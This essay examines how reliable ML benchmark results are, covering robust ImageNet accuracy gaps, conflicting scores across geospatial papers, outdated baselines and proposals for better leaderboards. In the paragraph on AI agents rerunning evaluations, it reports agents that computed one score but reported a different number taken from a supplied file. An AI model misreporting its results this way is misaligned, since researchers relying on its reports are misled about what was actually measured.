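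The median is less sensitive to the extra-data flag. It is 82.5% without the flagged models and 82.6% with them. But it depends on which 105 models Hugging Face kept. If the site added a hundred small networks, the median would fall and adversarial training would appear to reduce accuracy by less.

For the matched-architecture baselines, Bunzel took accuracies from the original architecture papers and from PyTorch's first sets of weights, deliberately avoiding the weights from PyTorch's improved recipes. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 with 64.0% clean accuracy is 12.1 points behind PyTorch's old ResNet-50 weights and 16.9 points behind the new ones.

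Both figures are useful. The old weights come from a short, simple recipe, so they may be a closer match for early robust ResNets, which weren't trained with the new recipes either. Someone choosing a network today would compare the robust model with the new weights, which they would otherwise use. Switching to the new weights has a moderate effect on the average, since PyTorch has improved weights for only some architectures. If the baselines for six of the 30 entries rose by 4.7 points, the mean gap would increase from 8.5 to about 9.5.

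Networks with the same architecture can also differ in image size, length of training and pretraining. The 8.5 points therefore don't cleanly measure the effect of adversarial training, although *VanillaBench* says that this comparison isolates it. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to train each network twice, once with attacks and once without, and keep everything else the same.

One ImageNet entry beats its matched baseline by 0.39 points, which would be remarkable for a robust model. It is almost certainly the ordinary ResNet-50 that RobustBench lists for comparison, which has zero accuracy under attack and 76.5% clean accuracy, compared with 76.13% for PyTorch's old weights. Without this entry, the mean gaps to the best, median and matched models would be 18.0, 9.6 and 8.8 points.

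The text of *VanillaBench* has other errors. It names a ConvNeXt as the model with the smallest gap to the median, but the number fits MixedNUTS, whose clean accuracy is 81.48%. One caption gives an ImageNet reference of 93.58%, which is higher than any score in the study's tables. The tables are more reliable, since their gaps are consistent with the clean accuracies in RobustBench's documentation.

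None of these corrections removes the gap. The robust ImageNet models are about 9 points less accurate than ordinary models with the same architecture, and 14 or more points less accurate than the best networks.

### When papers disagree about the same model

*VanillaBench* combines accuracies that different groups measured, which works only if those groups would have got similar numbers for the same model. Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, tested this assumption for networks that learn from satellite images. They collected 11,488 results from 152 papers and looked for cases in which at least two papers reported the same model, dataset, metric and type of test. There were 252:

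| Difference between highest and lowest score | Number of the 252 results |
|---|---|
| 5 points or more | 47 (18.7%) |
| 10 points or more | 18 (7.1%) |
| 20 points or more | 6 (2.4%) |

The model CROMA scored 30.1 in one paper and 62.2 in another for outlining cashew plantations. The score measures how well the predicted areas overlap the labelled ones. The papers don't include enough detail about their test set-ups to explain the difference, so it may not mean that a replication failed. For example, one group may have added a stronger final stage to the network.

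Most results agreed closely, with a median difference of 0.1 points. But papers often copy scores from one another, so the small median is weak evidence that independent tests give the same result. Corley and colleagues used language models to extract the data and checked disagreements between two extraction passes by hand, but some errors probably remain.

There doesn't seem to be a comparable audit of ImageNet papers, and the satellite figures shouldn't be assumed to apply to them. Nearly all ImageNet researchers use the same 50,000 images and the same metric, while the satellite papers used 401 different benchmarks, so plain ImageNet accuracy for a given set of weights probably varies much less. Robustness scores can vary more, because testers can score models over 200 or 1,000 classes and use stored or freshly corrupted images. Two papers' ImageNet-A scores for one BiT network differ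 by at least 20 points, which would be among the most extreme cases in the satellite audit if both used the same weights.

Ritzert found a related problem, outdated baselines, in an analysis of 27,723 results from 885 papers on graph learning. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one method's score was significantly lower than a score another paper had already published for the same method. Outdated baselines make new methods look better than they are.

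The percentage makes the problem look worse than it is, because a paper with many baselines is more likely to include a weak one. If each score had a 10% chance of being outdated, a paper with ten scores would have a 65% chance of including at least one outdated score. Ritzert also didn't correct for testing thousands of differences, and some of the "better" scores may come from easier protocols. Still, the individual gaps were often large. In 38.5% of cases, using the best published score would have moved the method at least halfway to the record.

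### Proposals and their costs

Corley and colleagues propose that authors release their weights, test on a shared set of benchmarks, mark each baseline as copied or rerun, report variation between runs, and separate the effect of the data from that of the model. They also propose that the field build one shared evaluation program. Most of these proposals would apply equally well to ImageNet.

The easiest change is to label each baseline as copied or rerun. For a copied score, the table would name the source and its protocol, and for a rerun it would give the settings. If a rerun score differed greatly from the original, the paper would have to report the difference. The ImageNet-C leaderboard's note on the Patch Uniform baseline already does this.

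Unlike labels, a maintained table might help authors find the best earlier score. Ritzert found fewer outdated scores on OGB, a set of graph benchmarks with its own leaderboard, than on most other datasets. OGB is also newer than many of them, so the leaderboard may not fully explain the difference.

**Shared evaluation code** would standardize many choices that now differ between ImageNet papers, such as resizing, cropping and which classes a model may predict. Language model researchers already have a widely used package with numbered versions of each test, and RobustBench does something similar for attacks. But shared code needs maintenance, and a mistake in it affects everyone who uses it. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) found such mistakes in HAL, a leaderboard for AI agents. Rerunning the released code would only have reproduced them. The maintainers fixed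 the code quickly, but the published scores stayed the same because nobody had recomputed them.

RobustBench did recompute its scores after its double-cropping mistake, which is possible only if the maintainers can still run the models.

Released weights make such corrections possible, but 39% of the papers in the satellite audit released none. Corley and colleagues accept that licences, security rules or commercial interests sometimes prevent a release, and ask authors to state the reason. Strictly requiring released weights for ImageNet would exclude some of the top models in the accuracy table. A leaderboard could keep them and mark their scores as unverified, as RobustBench does temporarily.

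AI agents could rerun evaluations with less effort, but they also make mistakes. *RECLAIM* (2026), a study of agents that try to reproduce machine learning papers, describes agents testing the wrong set of weights or the wrong part of a dataset. Some computed one number but reported a different one from a file supplied with the paper's code. A reproduced score therefore needs a record of exactly what the agent ran.

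**Repeated training runs** require the most compute of any proposal. Corley and colleagues ask for at least three runs where compute allows. Three runs take 660 GPU-hours for a ResNet-50 with recipe A2, but would take about 60,000 core-days for the best CoAtNet. For models that large, they ask only that researchers say they trained the network once, and not claim a clear improvement unless the gain is larger than normal variation. Many of the gains that set ImageNet records since 2021 would not be large enough.

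**Data controls** would require at least one comparison in which the old and new models learn from the same public images. Of the 126 satellite papers that named their pretraining data, 94 used a combination that no other paper used. ImageNet researchers already have a common training set in ImageNet-1k. MaxViT's developers, for instance, reported results with ImageNet-1k alone as well as with ImageNet-21k and JFT. However, a design that needs billions of images to show its strengths may do poorly when trained on fewer. Corley and colleagues ask authors who use private data to show how much of a gain comes from it.

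In their 2025 position paper on automatic leaderboards, Timmer, Wan and Hou propose that tables include every result, with details such as the architecture and training settings. Most extraction systems keep only a paper's best score, which hides failed variants and weak baselines.

Timmer, Bölücü and Wan (2026), in *MetaLead*, tried part of this by hand on 43 papers about language processing. An earlier dataset had 295 best scores from these papers, while *MetaLead* has 3,568 results, more than half of them baselines. *MetaLead* labels each result as a baseline, a proposed method or a variation of one, and lists the training and test datasets in separate fields. Two annotators agreed closely on the labels, but the work required an average of 83 entries per paper instead of 7. Readers would also need good filters to use a table twelve times as long.

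*MetaLead*'s format would separate the MaxViT-B pretrained on JFT from the one that used only ImageNet-1k. But three of MaxViT-B's rows differ only in image size, and the format has no field for that. ImageNet tables would need fields for image size, training recipe and evaluation protocol. For robustness tests, they would also need a field for whether the model adapts to the test images.

A fixed set of benchmarks could encourage researchers to tune their models to it. Corley and colleagues suggest updating the set and withholding some test data, as the ImageNet competition did. They also don't want reviewers to reject a paper just for missing one of the six points. Reviewers should ask whether the missing check could change the paper's main claim. For a paper that presents a new architecture, a data control matters more than a licence for the weights, but the licence matters more if the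 paper offers a network for others to use.
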